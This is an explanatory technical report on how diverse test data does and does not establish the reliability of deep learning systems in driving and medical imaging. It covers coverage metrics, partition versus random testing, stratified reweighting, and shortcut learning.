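# Diversity of test data for deep learning systems in safety-critical and security-critical use

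## What a test set is and what it is supposed to show

A test set is a collection of inputs, each with a correct answer or a pass criterion, that developers use to judge a finished deep learning system. The score is usually the share of these inputs that the system handles correctly, and it often determines whether a product ships. This works tolerably well for many uses. People disagree about whether it works for a car that must brake for pedestrians or for software that reads cancer scans, and much of the disagreement is about what the test set contains. Some argue that the score is misleading unless the inputs cover the different types the system will meet in use. The main reply is that a varied test set reveals faults but does not by itself show how often the system will fail.

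### Training and held-out testing

A deep learning system is a program built around a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To make a pedestrian detector, developers collect images and pay people to mark the pedestrians in them. A training procedure then runs each image through the network, compares the output with the marks, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the images, the weights encode some way of telling pedestrians from lampposts. No engineer wrote that rule, and in general nobody can work it out just by inspecting the weights.

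A network this flexible can memorise its training images, and many image classifiers make no errors at all on them, so a score on the training data is close to worthless. Developers therefore hold some data back. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" on which machine learning turns: split the data, allow anything on the training part, and rank models on the test part. For a network f and n test inputs x₁ … xₙ with correct answers y₁ … yₙ, the usual score is

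accuracy = (number of inputs for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ) / n.

Accuracy on a test set estimates the share of correct outputs on new inputs, provided that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same source as the inputs in use. When this condition holds, the method is robust. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred public competitions in which entrants repeatedly checked their progress against one held-out set, while a second set, used only once, determined the final ranking. Comparing results on the two sets revealed little evidence that entrants had tuned their models to the first.

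Developers commonly collect one dataset and split it at random into a training set and a test set, so anything missing from the collection is missing from both. The two sets may also contain nearly identical items. A car's camera records many frames a second, and a random split will put some frames in the training set and their near-identical neighbours in the test set. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the common violations of independence, one of the dataset properties in ISO/PAS 8800, a safety specification for AI in road vehicles. Its other example is a pair of datasets from the same streets in the same weather.

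How much this inflates a score varies a good deal. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that about 800 of the 10,000 test images (8%) in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, are near-duplicates of training images, and that most classifiers get 99% to 100% of them right. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) gives a lower figure of 3.3% for CIFAR-10 and 10% for the related CIFAR-100. Even 8% inflates a CIFAR-10 score only slightly. A classifier that scores 93% overall and gets every near-duplicate right scores (93 − 8) / 92, or about 92.4%, on the rest.

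The effect is larger in driving. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for systems that turn sensor data directly into a planned path, lie within four metres of a training scene. They redrew the split so that the training and test areas hardly overlap, retrained the systems, and compared the old and new versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Three systems with cameras or lidar scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower (out of 100) after training on the new split. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, scored 1.5 points lower. For the system with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points in places covered by the old split's training drives and 0.7 points elsewhere, which is hard to explain unless the system had memorised those places. Earlier work that removed Pittsburgh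 from the training data found no such effect, but some of its test scenes were artificially re-rendered. When Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test on recorded scenes, two systems lost about 11 points there.

Developers can avoid having near-identical images in both the training and test sets by splitting the data along natural lines. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that each city in Cityscapes, a collection of street images, appears in only one part of the split. Splitting by city does not fill gaps in the data, so if a collection has no night scenes, its test set won't have any either.

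### Safety-critical and security-critical uses

A test score is one part of quality assurance, which means establishing that a product meets its requirements and continues to meet them. According to *Secure Deep Learning Engineering*, a 2018 survey of 223 works, AI researchers mainly check whether a model reaches high accuracy on a prepared test set, while software engineers also evaluate robustness, look for defects, and consider matters such as efficiency.

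The assurance a product needs depends on the consequences of its failure. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* calls a system safety-critical if its failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. According to IEEE's *Safety Critical*, such systems face special demands for verification and for the evidence of reliability that developers must produce before deployment. In safety-critical use, the harm is accidental, with causes such as fog, an odd posture or a worn sensor. A use is security-critical when an opponent wants the system to fail, as with face recognition on a locked door. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also distinguishes unintentional from intentional harm.

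The difference affects how much a rare input matters. A weakness that is triggered by accident once in a million drives does limited damage, but an opponent who discovers it can exploit it every day. One system may face both problems, yet engineers often treat them separately. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety argument for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a simulator. The paper leaves out security because the safety standard it follows covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks.

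### Size, representativeness, coverage and diversity

People describe test sets as large, representative, comprehensive or diverse, often as if the words were interchangeable. "Representative" causes the most confusion. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) found that some writers use it for a sample that has every group in the same proportion as the population, while others use it for a sample that includes every group in any proportion. This report uses the terms as follows.

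- Size is the number of inputs.
- Representativeness is how closely the shares of input types in the test set match their shares in use. An input type is a group of inputs with a common property relevant to failure, such as night scenes or scans from one make of scanner.
- Coverage is the fraction of a stated list of items that the test set reaches. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) gives the formula as items present divided by items required, so that sales records from 8 of a country's 10 regions have 80% coverage.
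- Diversity is how much the inputs differ from one another under a stated measure.

SMIRK's final test set contains 1,848 pedestrian scenarios, filmed at ten frames a second, but only three human figures. The simulator offered eight figures. The team used three for development, two for internal tests, and the remaining three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) for the final test set. Every figure went through the same 616 scenarios, so the final set has 3 × 616 = 1,848. In 560 of the 616 scenarios, the figure crossed the road from the left or the right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moved along the road, towards the car or away from it.

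That is a fair size, and it covers all 616 movements on the list. Representativeness is poor because every combination has equal weight. A figure running down the middle of the road towards the car counts as much as one walking straight across, and no real street has that mix. Diversity is reasonable for movement but low for appearance, with three bodies in three outfits. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the images have limited diversity, so they kept each figure within a single data set. The 100% coverage also depends entirely on the list. All the children in the simulator's catalogue are boys, so adding "girls" to the list would lower coverage even if the images stayed the same.

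None of this is a serious criticism of a demonstrator with a deliberately minimal operational domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. A month of film from ordinary commuter cars would have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It would include walkers and runners in the right proportions for those roads, but might never include a child running out between parked cars.

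With a fixed budget, coverage conflicts with representativeness, because each extra rare case improves coverage but moves the proportions of cases further from those in use. Engineers therefore do better to check the two properties separately. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) does this for two neural networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. It first checks that the data populate every part of the operational domain, then compares their distribution with a target, and concludes that no single measure is enough. Its target distributions were assumptions, which is a common weakness. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown. Checking coverage does not require knowing that distribution, only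 a list of what the data should cover.

### The argument for diverse test data

Diversity matters because a network's errors tend to come in groups. An underlying weakness, or fault, such as trouble with dark clothing at dusk, produces wrong outputs on many similar inputs. A test set with no inputs from that group cannot reveal the fault, however many daytime images it contains. Engineers can read hand-written code to see how it treats an untested case, but they mostly cannot do this with a network, so good behaviour on one type of input is weak evidence about another.

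Test data and training data tend to have the same gaps, because both usually come from one collection. Input types that the network never learned are then also missing from the test, so the score doesn't measure performance where the system is most likely to fail. The missing types matter little in a film recommender. In a safety-critical use, however, a few rare types may account for most of the harm while barely affecting an average over all inputs, and in a security-critical use an attacker will look for them. For such uses, a score is evidence of safety only if the test set covers every input type in the operational domain that is known to matter, with enough variety within each type to expose more than one fault.

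By this argument, diversity is necessary but not necessarily sufficient. A test set built to include rare types of input does not have natural proportions, so its raw score is not a failure rate for normal operation. The argument also assumes that someone can list the relevant types, and that testers can find or make valid inputs for them, meaning inputs that could occur in the operational domain and have a clear correct answer. The first assumption looks more fragile, because the people who write the list often also planned the data collection.

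### Origin of the argument

The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers have long measured code coverage, the fraction of a program's statements or branches that the tests execute, because a line that no test has run may hide any bug. The measure does not carry over directly to neural networks, which lack an explicit control flow (*Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, 2019). Nearly every input passes through the same sequence of operations, so one image can execute all the code. Researchers looked for substitutes, including neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that the tests activate. In 2018, *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* still listed measuring test-data quality among the problems that needed work.

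Mani, Tamilselvam and colleagues (2019), in *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, proposed judging a test set by where its inputs fall in the network's feature space, the internal numerical description that the network computes for each image. Inputs of one class form a cluster there, with a centre, and between clusters run the boundaries where the network changes its answer. In handwriting, 1 and 7 overlap and 1 and 8 hardly do, so a good test set should include the confusable cases. They defined four measures:

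- Spread over classes is nᵢ × c / n for class i, where nᵢ is the number of test inputs in the class, c the number of classes and n the size of the test set. The ideal is 1. (The formula as printed has c in the denominator, an evident misprint.)
- Centroid positioning is the share of a class's test inputs that lie within a set radius of the class centre. Lower is better.
- Boundary conditioning is the share on which the network's confidence falls in a set middling range.
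- Pairwise boundary conditioning is the same share for each pair of classes.

The team applied the new measures to five public image collections and three networks. The standard test sets scored well on an older measure, how closely the test distribution matches the training distribution, but the new measures showed gaps in their coverage. On two collections of digits, MNIST and SVHN, the two more accurate networks placed most test images in the easy region near the class centres. The team then generated new test samples by altering features and converting them back into images. On samples near the class boundaries, accuracy fell to about 10% for the ten-class collections. The network VGG-19 had 99.6% accuracy on the standard MNIST test set, but only about 44% on the new MNIST samples, even those near the class centres.

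These drops in accuracy are less alarming than they sound. On CIFAR-10, all three networks stayed close to 10 per cent whatever the mix of samples, which is what random guessing among ten classes would achieve. This suggests unreadable images at least as much as weak networks. Mani and colleagues concede that samples near a boundary may confuse a human and need not correspond to any valid image, and that their thresholds are heuristic. The measures also depend on the network, so the same test set, oddly, scores worse with a better network, because a better network pushes inputs away from its boundaries. The work's lasting contribution is probably to have asked how a test set is spread, more than the particular answers it gave.

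Deokuliar, Sangwan and colleagues, a separate group at Pennsylvania State University, studied the question in *Improving Testing of Deep-learning Systems*, published in the ACM's magazine *Queue* in 2023. They planted faults in copies of three small networks and measured the share that a test set exposed. On MNIST, the share rose from 0.58–0.60 to 0.64–0.67 after they added generated images on which the networks had disagreed. The additions also made each test set 8% to 11% larger, and the article reports no run with the same number of ordinary images added, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from variety. Their stated goal was also narrower than the argument above. They wanted test data that diversely represent the training distribution, and such data have the same gaps as the training data.

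Both groups relied on MNIST, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes as essentially solved, with accuracy of about 99.87%. Researchers have since proposed many more measures of test-set quality. In *ADEPT*, Burnham (2026) found that the implementations of these measures were fragmented. Some needed access to the training data and others needed a separately trained model, so he built a common tool to run them side by side.

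## How average scores hide failures, and what a varied test set can and cannot estimate

### Share times error

An overall error rate is a weighted average of the error rates on different types of input. Suppose that the inputs in use fall into k types that do not overlap, that type i makes up a share pᵢ of them, and that the system fails on a fraction θᵢ of type i. The overall error rate is then

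θ = p₁θ₁ + p₂θ₂ + … + pₖθₖ.

Overall accuracy weights each type of input by its share of the test set, so a system can fail very often on a rare type with hardly any effect on the total. Take a test set of 10,000 inputs, 10 of which belong to a rare type, such as people lying in the road at night. If the system fails on 0.5% of every type, its accuracy is 99.50%. If it fails on half of the rare type and 0.5% of the rest, it makes about 55 errors and its accuracy is 99.45%. Failing on all ten would lower its accuracy only to 99.40%. These differences are too small to detect from the score, because accuracy on a random sample of 10,000 inputs varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points.

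Accuracy also gives every failure the same weight. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, object to this for pedestrian detectors. For a car at 30 km/h, missing a pedestrian 500 metres away almost certainly does not matter, but common metrics count that miss the same as one directly in front of the car. This makes the detector in their example look more dangerous than it is, but it could also make a detector look safer than it is if its misses were few but close to the car.

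Engineers can correct for this by giving failures on type i a severity weight sᵢ and summing pᵢθᵢsᵢ over all types to get the expected harm per input. In the example above, if a failure on the rare type is 10 times as bad as an ordinary failure, the rare type accounts for half of the expected harm. At 100 times as bad, its share is 91%, and at 1,000 times it is 99%. Accuracy is 99.45% in all three cases. The weights are a matter of judgement, but it is not excessive to weight a pedestrian's death 100 times as heavily as unnecessary braking.

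### What a few tests per type can show

One remedy is to report the error rate for each type separately, but ten inputs per type are very few. A system that fails on a fraction θ of a type passes n independent tests of it with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. If it fails one time in ten, it passes ten tests about 35% of the time. If it failed that often on each of 100 types, about 35 of them would show no failures.

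If n tests produce no failures, the highest failure rate θ still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the solution to (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) give the general form in *Proportional sampling strategy* as 1 − α^(1/n) for confidence 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the bounds are as follows.

| Independent tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
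| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Beyond about 30 tests, the bound is close to 3/n. The top row matters for coverage measures because they often count a type as covered once the test set contains a single example, even though a single pass rules out only very high failure rates.

These figures also support choosing test inputs deliberately. If a type makes up one input in a thousand, a team needs about 299,000 random inputs to collect 299 examples of it, and nearly all of those inputs will be of types the team has already tested heavily. Seeking out the rare type directly reduces the number of inputs needed to 299.

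The tests must be independent. SMIRK's final test set has 616 scenarios with a child, but the same child appears in all of them. These scenarios are closer to one test than to 616 as evidence of how well the detector works on children who look different from one another.

### Networks with the same score

Average scores have another weakness. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data. The held-out data give no reason to prefer one of these networks to another, and which one a team gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the order of the training images.

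To find out whether this matters, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection, changing only the seed. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million other images, varying the seed only in the last stage of training. Then they ran all the copies on stress tests, test sets each built to probe one kind of difficulty. Four of these used the standard test images with a severe distortion. Another, ObjectNet, has new photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table shows mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

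| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low or high contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The drop in average scores is ordinary distribution shift, which earlier work had already documented. The new finding was how much scores varied between copies of the same model. Copies of ResNet-50 that scored almost the same on the standard test set differed by several points on pixelated images. Choosing the copy with the best standard score would not have helped much, because standard scores showed no clear correlation with scores on the distorted images. On ObjectNet, the scores varied less between copies and the correlation was somewhat stronger.

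The medical results are more relevant to safety but rest on less data. The team trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease and tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on the new camera than on the standard test set, and the smaller sample (287 images against 3,712) does not fully explain the increase. The evidence from ten copies of a skin-disease classifier was weak. Their accuracy varied more than chance would predict for only one of the four skin types checked (p = 0.03), and the team describes that analysis as exploratory.

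All these networks are old, and the spread in current ones may be larger or smaller. Whatever the spread, a test set cannot distinguish two networks that behave differently only on inputs it lacks. A good stress-test result applies only to the trained network that was tested, so a team that retrains with a new seed has to run the stress tests again, even if the standard score has not changed.

### The objection from random testing

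The main objection to favouring variety is that only a sample drawn in the way that inputs arise in use directly estimates the failure rate. This objection comes from software engineering, where people argued about it for two decades before anyone applied it to neural networks.

The dispute was between partition testing and random testing. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into groups and tests at least one from each. In random testing, the tester ignores the groups and draws from all possible inputs. Chen and colleagues trace the dispute to two textbooks of the late 1970s. One called random testing probably the poorest method available, while the other recommended it for a program's final test.

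Most people expected partition testing to win easily. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, ran simulations and concluded that random testing may often be the more cost-effective. Two formulas explain how this can be. If a fraction θ of all inputs cause failure, n random tests find at least one failure with probability

P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ.

If the tester instead takes nᵢ inputs from group i, where a fraction θᵢ cause failure, the probability is

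P(partition) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)ⁿ¹ × (1 − θ₂)ⁿ² × … × (1 − θₖ)ⁿᵏ.

If a program fails on 8 of its 100 possible inputs, two random tests find a failure with probability 1 − 0.92² = 0.154. The tester could instead divide the inputs into a group of 1 and a group of 99 and test one input from each. If all 8 failing inputs are in the large group, the test from the small group cannot find one, and the chance of finding a failure is 8/99, or 0.081. If one group contains exactly the 8 failing inputs, the chance is 1. Dividing the inputs can therefore nearly halve the chance of finding a failure or raise it to 1, and the tester usually cannot tell in advance which will happen.

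Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed mathematically that partition testing does well when some group has a high density of failures, and badly when the failures sit in large groups that get few tests. They also showed that with groups of equal size and equal numbers of tests, partition testing is never worse than random testing. Chen and colleagues describe how later work extended this result to groups of any size, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. With proportional allocation, the probability that n tests miss every failure is the nth power of a weighted geometric mean of the values 1 − θᵢ, where θᵢ is the failure rate in group i. For random testing, it is the nth power of the corresponding weighted arithmetic mean, 1 − θ, where θ is the overall failure rate, and a geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic one.

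Proportional allocation is guaranteed to do at least as well as random testing, but its advantage is small. If the 100 inputs form two groups of 50, with one test in each, the chance of finding a failure lies between 0.154 and 0.160, depending on how the 8 failures are split. In one set of experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, a version of the method with equal-sized groups improved on random testing by 7.5% on average. No other allocation is safe for every program, so giving a rare type of input more than its share of tests assumes that failures are concentrated there.

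That bet looks better for neural networks than it did for the programs of the 1980s. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) reran Duran and Ntafos's simulation with many settings. In the original model, each group had a 2% chance of a failure rate near 100%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 5%. Testing one input from each of 25 groups was only slightly better than testing 25 random inputs, and 32 random tests were enough to match it. Making the groups more uniform hardly changed this. Partition testing had a clear advantage only in models where small groups, which random tests seldom reach, had high failure rates. This will often be true of a neural network, because types of input that are rare in use tend to be rare in the training data too, so the network has had little chance to learn them.

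Hamlet and Taylor mainly asked how confident a tester can be in a program after the tests find no failures. If the program handles about 4.6 million random inputs without failing, the tester can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a million uses. One successful test in each of 100 groups of inputs gives high confidence only that it fails less than about once in 25 uses, however cleverly the tester chose the groups. Hamlet and Taylor were especially suspicious of release tests built from old debugging tests. Once programmers have fixed the faults those tests exposed, passing them again is little evidence that the program is reliable. The same problem arises when developers of neural networks add failed test cases to the training data and then report the improved score on those cases.

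Later citations tend to leave out the limits of their scepticism. They called partition testing an essential part of software development and considered it the only approach for catastrophic failures, which may be too rare to show up in random tests before they happen in use. Nair, James and colleagues (1998) also defended partition testing, on statistical grounds, in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*.

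### Finding failures and estimating reliability

In these comparisons a method scored well if it was likely to find at least one failure. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, asked instead how reliable the program is after testers have fixed what they found. They distinguish debug testing, which hunts for failures, from operational testing, which draws inputs as they occur in use. Suppose that a program has several separate regions of failing inputs, that users hit region i with probability qᵢ per use, and that debug testers hit it with probability dᵢ per test. If each discovery leads to a repair that removes the whole region, the expected failure probability after T debug tests is

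q₁(1 − d₁)ᵀ + q₂(1 − d₂)ᵀ + … + qₘ(1 − dₘ)ᵀ.

For operational testing, qᵢ replaces dᵢ. The formula allows for a case called the debugger's nightmare, in which testers find and fix many failures, all in regions that users almost never reach, so the product gets no better.

In one of their numerical examples, the better testing method depends on the budget. A program has 20 failure regions and a failure probability of 0.0029. Debug testers are good at finding the largest region but have almost no chance of finding the other 19. After 400 tests, the expected failure probability is 0.00226 with debug testing and 0.00250 with operational testing. The two methods are level at around 1,300 tests. After 10,000 tests, debug testing is still at 0.0019 because it has found no other regions, while operational testing has reached 0.0007. A team with a small budget should therefore use debug testing, and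 a team with a large one should switch to operational testing at some point. The right point is hard to know in advance because it depends on failures that nobody has found yet.

In these models, a failure matters only if it is frequent. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and suggest applying the analysis separately to each level of severity. The models also rest on the assumption that a repair removes one failure region and adds no new failures. This is optimistic for ordinary software and more so for neural networks, because retraining can change the answers on many inputs at once. The results on which method improves a product faster therefore apply only loosely to networks. The point about estimation applies fully, because it depends on how the tester chose the inputs and requires no assumption about the program.

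Writers on machine learning have since made the same distinction. In *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts*, Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues (2021) call the search for weak points "analysis" and reserve "testing" for quantitative evidence from a representative sample. For example, a test might have to show with 99.9% confidence that accuracy is at least 95%. Willers and colleagues warn that adding rare critical scenes to a test set interferes with using it to estimate general performance, and mention putting those scenes in a separate set as an alternative.

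### Reweighting a varied test set

A separate set is not strictly necessary. Survey statisticians solved a similar problem long ago: they interview extra people from small groups and then weight the answers back to the groups' true shares. For test sets this is called stratified sampling. If the system fails on fᵢ of nᵢ tests of type i, the estimate of the overall failure rate is

θ̂ = p₁(f₁/n₁) + p₂(f₂/n₂) + … + pₖ(fₖ/nₖ).

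This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, whatever numbers of tests the team chose for the different types. Its variance is

Var(θ̂) = p₁²θ₁(1 − θ₁)/n₁ + … + pₖ²θₖ(1 − θₖ)/nₖ,

compared with θ(1 − θ)/n for n purely random tests.

The earlier system fails on half of a rare type and 0.5% of everything else. If the team runs 1,000 of its 10,000 tests on the rare type instead of 10, it should see about 500 failures there and 45 among the other 9,000. The raw accuracy would then be 94.55%, which doesn't describe any real situation. Weighting each failure rate by how often that type occurs in use gives 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055, so the accuracy in use is still 99.45%.

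In this example, a varied test set with extra tests of the rare type estimates the overall failure rate about as precisely as a random one, with a standard deviation of 0.074 percentage points for both. For the rare type's own failure rate, the standard deviation falls from about 16 points with the random set to 1.6 with the varied set. If failures on the rare type are 100 times as harmful as others, the varied set also estimates expected harm, the quantity that matters most, about 13 times as precisely.

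Sometimes a team has no list of types but can guess which individual inputs are likely to fail, for instance because the network reports low confidence. It can then draw input i from a pool of N inputs with probability πᵢ, choosing higher values for the suspicious ones, and correct for this afterwards. The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator does so by dividing each result by the probability of drawing that input:

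θ̂ = (1/nN) × (z₁/π₁ + z₂/π₂ + … + zₙ/πₙ),

where zⱼ is 1 if the jth test fails and 0 if it passes, and πⱼ is the probability of drawing the input used in that test. A failure on an input that was twice as likely to be drawn counts half as much. The variance is

Var(θ̂) = (1/n) × (S/N² − θ²),

where S is the sum of 1/πᵢ over all failing inputs in the pool. It is small if the guesses were good. It can become very large if the network fails on inputs that looked safe, because each such input has a tiny πᵢ and adds a huge term. Confident mistakes are the weak spot of this method, and they are also a common kind of mistake for neural networks.

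Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested an adaptive version of this idea, called DeepEST, on five combinations of network and image collection. DeepEST moves towards clusters of suspicious inputs as the tests proceed, draws some inputs at random, and reweights the results. For each combination, they drew 200 tests from a pool of 10,000 images and compared the estimated accuracy with the true accuracy, repeating this 30 times.

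The paper's summary is that DeepEST finds 5 to 30 times as many failures with similar precision, but the detailed results are more mixed. The version guided by the network's confidence found the most failures. On the two networks for handwritten digits, which were about 99% accurate, it found more than 23 times as many as random sampling (65 against fewer than 3 in one case). On the least accurate network, which was right 70% of the time, it found 2.3 times as many. Its accuracy estimates were less precise than those from random sampling in all five cases. A version that combined confidence with distance from the training data found between 1.9 and 8.7 times as many failures as random sampling. Its estimates were clearly more precise in three cases and somewhat less precise in two, although 30 repetitions are too few to draw firm conclusions from the smaller differences.

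The same experiments show how small random samples can overestimate accuracy. For the most accurate network, 18 of 30 small random samples contained no failures, which gave an estimated accuracy of 100% when the true figure was 99.05%. This share is about what one would expect, since 50 random tests of such a network find no failure 62% of the time.

The same group later compared eight sampling methods, five of them new, in *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024). They report that the new methods did better than the older ones in almost all settings, which covered nine classification networks and two regression networks. They also stress that the results depend on how well the guiding signal, such as confidence, tracks failure. In the 2021 experiments, the "operational" pool was the standard test set of a public image collection, so the experiments show that reweighting can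 recover the accuracy on a known pool, but not that the pool resembled real use.

The main difficulty with the reply is that reweighting needs the true shares, and any error in them carries into the result. If the rare type makes up 0.5% of inputs instead of 0.1%, the accuracy in the example is 99.25%, and the harm from that type is five times as large. Random testing has the same problem, though it is harder to see. Chen and colleagues point out that developers of a new product often do not know how people will use it, that usage changes over time, and that different users have different habits. Stratified results have an advantage here because the team can recalculate with new values of pᵢ when the shares change, whereas a random sample of last year's inputs still reflects last year's shares.

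A more serious requirement is that the tests within each type must be a random sample of that type. A thousand night scenes that engineers staged or generated, or picked because they looked difficult, are not a random sample of night scenes, and changing the weights cannot correct for this. If a type is missing from the test set, it has no failure rate to put into the formula. Many test sets praised for their diversity fail to meet one of these requirements. They can still find faults, but their owners should not use the results to estimate a failure rate.

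### Why rare events defeat random testing

Where failures are very rare, random testing runs into trouble of its own. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they are as safe as human drivers. The two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used the same zero-failure argument as above, with miles in place of tests. If R is the probability of driving a mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

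n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. At the time, Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles.

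That is the best case, with no deaths. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the relative margin of error after x deaths is about 1.96/√x, and (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human rate, this means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. No regulator would allow a test that requires 96 deaths. Safer cars would take even longer to test because deaths would be rarer. Less severe outcomes are easier to measure. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for the zero-failure bound.

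A larger fleet could drive the 275 million miles sooner. Kalra (2016) noted in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could do it in about six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. But a fleet of that size is no longer a trial before release, and its faults are discovered in public use, as Waymo's robotaxi recalls of 2025 and 2026 illustrate. Each software update also changes the system under test, so strictly speaking the count of miles starts again.

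Testing each type of dangerous situation directly can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. If a situation arises once in a million miles and the car fails fatally in fewer than 1% of cases, the situation contributes less than one death per 100 million miles. Showing this would take about 300 million miles of ordinary driving, but only 299 independent tests of the situation itself, all without a failure. For 100 equally frequent situations that together arise once in a million miles, about 300 failure-free tests of each, or 30,000 in all, would show that their combined contribution is below the same limit. This works only if the frequencies are right and the staged or simulated tests are a fair sample of the real situations. It also doesn't measure the risk from situations missing from the list. For those, Frankl and colleagues' conclusion still holds that looking for failures may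 make a system extremely reliable, but demonstrating that reliability would take an infeasible amount of operational testing.

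## Test data from too few hospitals

Developers of medical software often take both their training and test data from one or two hospitals. The test set then has the same gaps as the training data. In addition, if some feature happens to accompany a disease at one hospital, it will do so in both sets, and a network can score well by detecting that feature instead of the disease.

### How a shortcut earns a good score

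A shortcut is a feature that predicts the correct answer in the data at hand but not reliably elsewhere. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine that prints a small label in the corner of the image. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and a crisp label may reduce it sooner than a faint shadow on the lung. The label still correlates with the disease in held-out images from the same hospital, so the model scores well on them. Adding more such images to the test set does not reveal the shortcut. The test set needs images that break this correlation, such as those of sick patients without the label and healthy patients with it.

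Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, looked for this effect in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. They trained one type of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, then tested each version on held-out images from every source. They measured the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the model scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it, and ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking.

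| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each network trained at one hospital did worse at the other. The network trained on both hospitals was no better within either hospital than a network trained there alone, yet its AUC on the pooled test set was 0.931 (last row). The pooled AUC was high because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of NIH's. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient has an AUC of 0.861. Because this rule gives only two scores, its AUC is the average of the share of pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai (about 92%) and the share of other images that came from NIH (about 80%).

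Pooling data from two hospitals therefore made the test set more diverse but also more misleading. Adding sources to a test set helps only if developers report results for each source, or at least make sure the source does not predict the answer.

To check this explanation, the team drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, which made the hospital a better clue to the diagnosis, the AUC rose to 0.899 on pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

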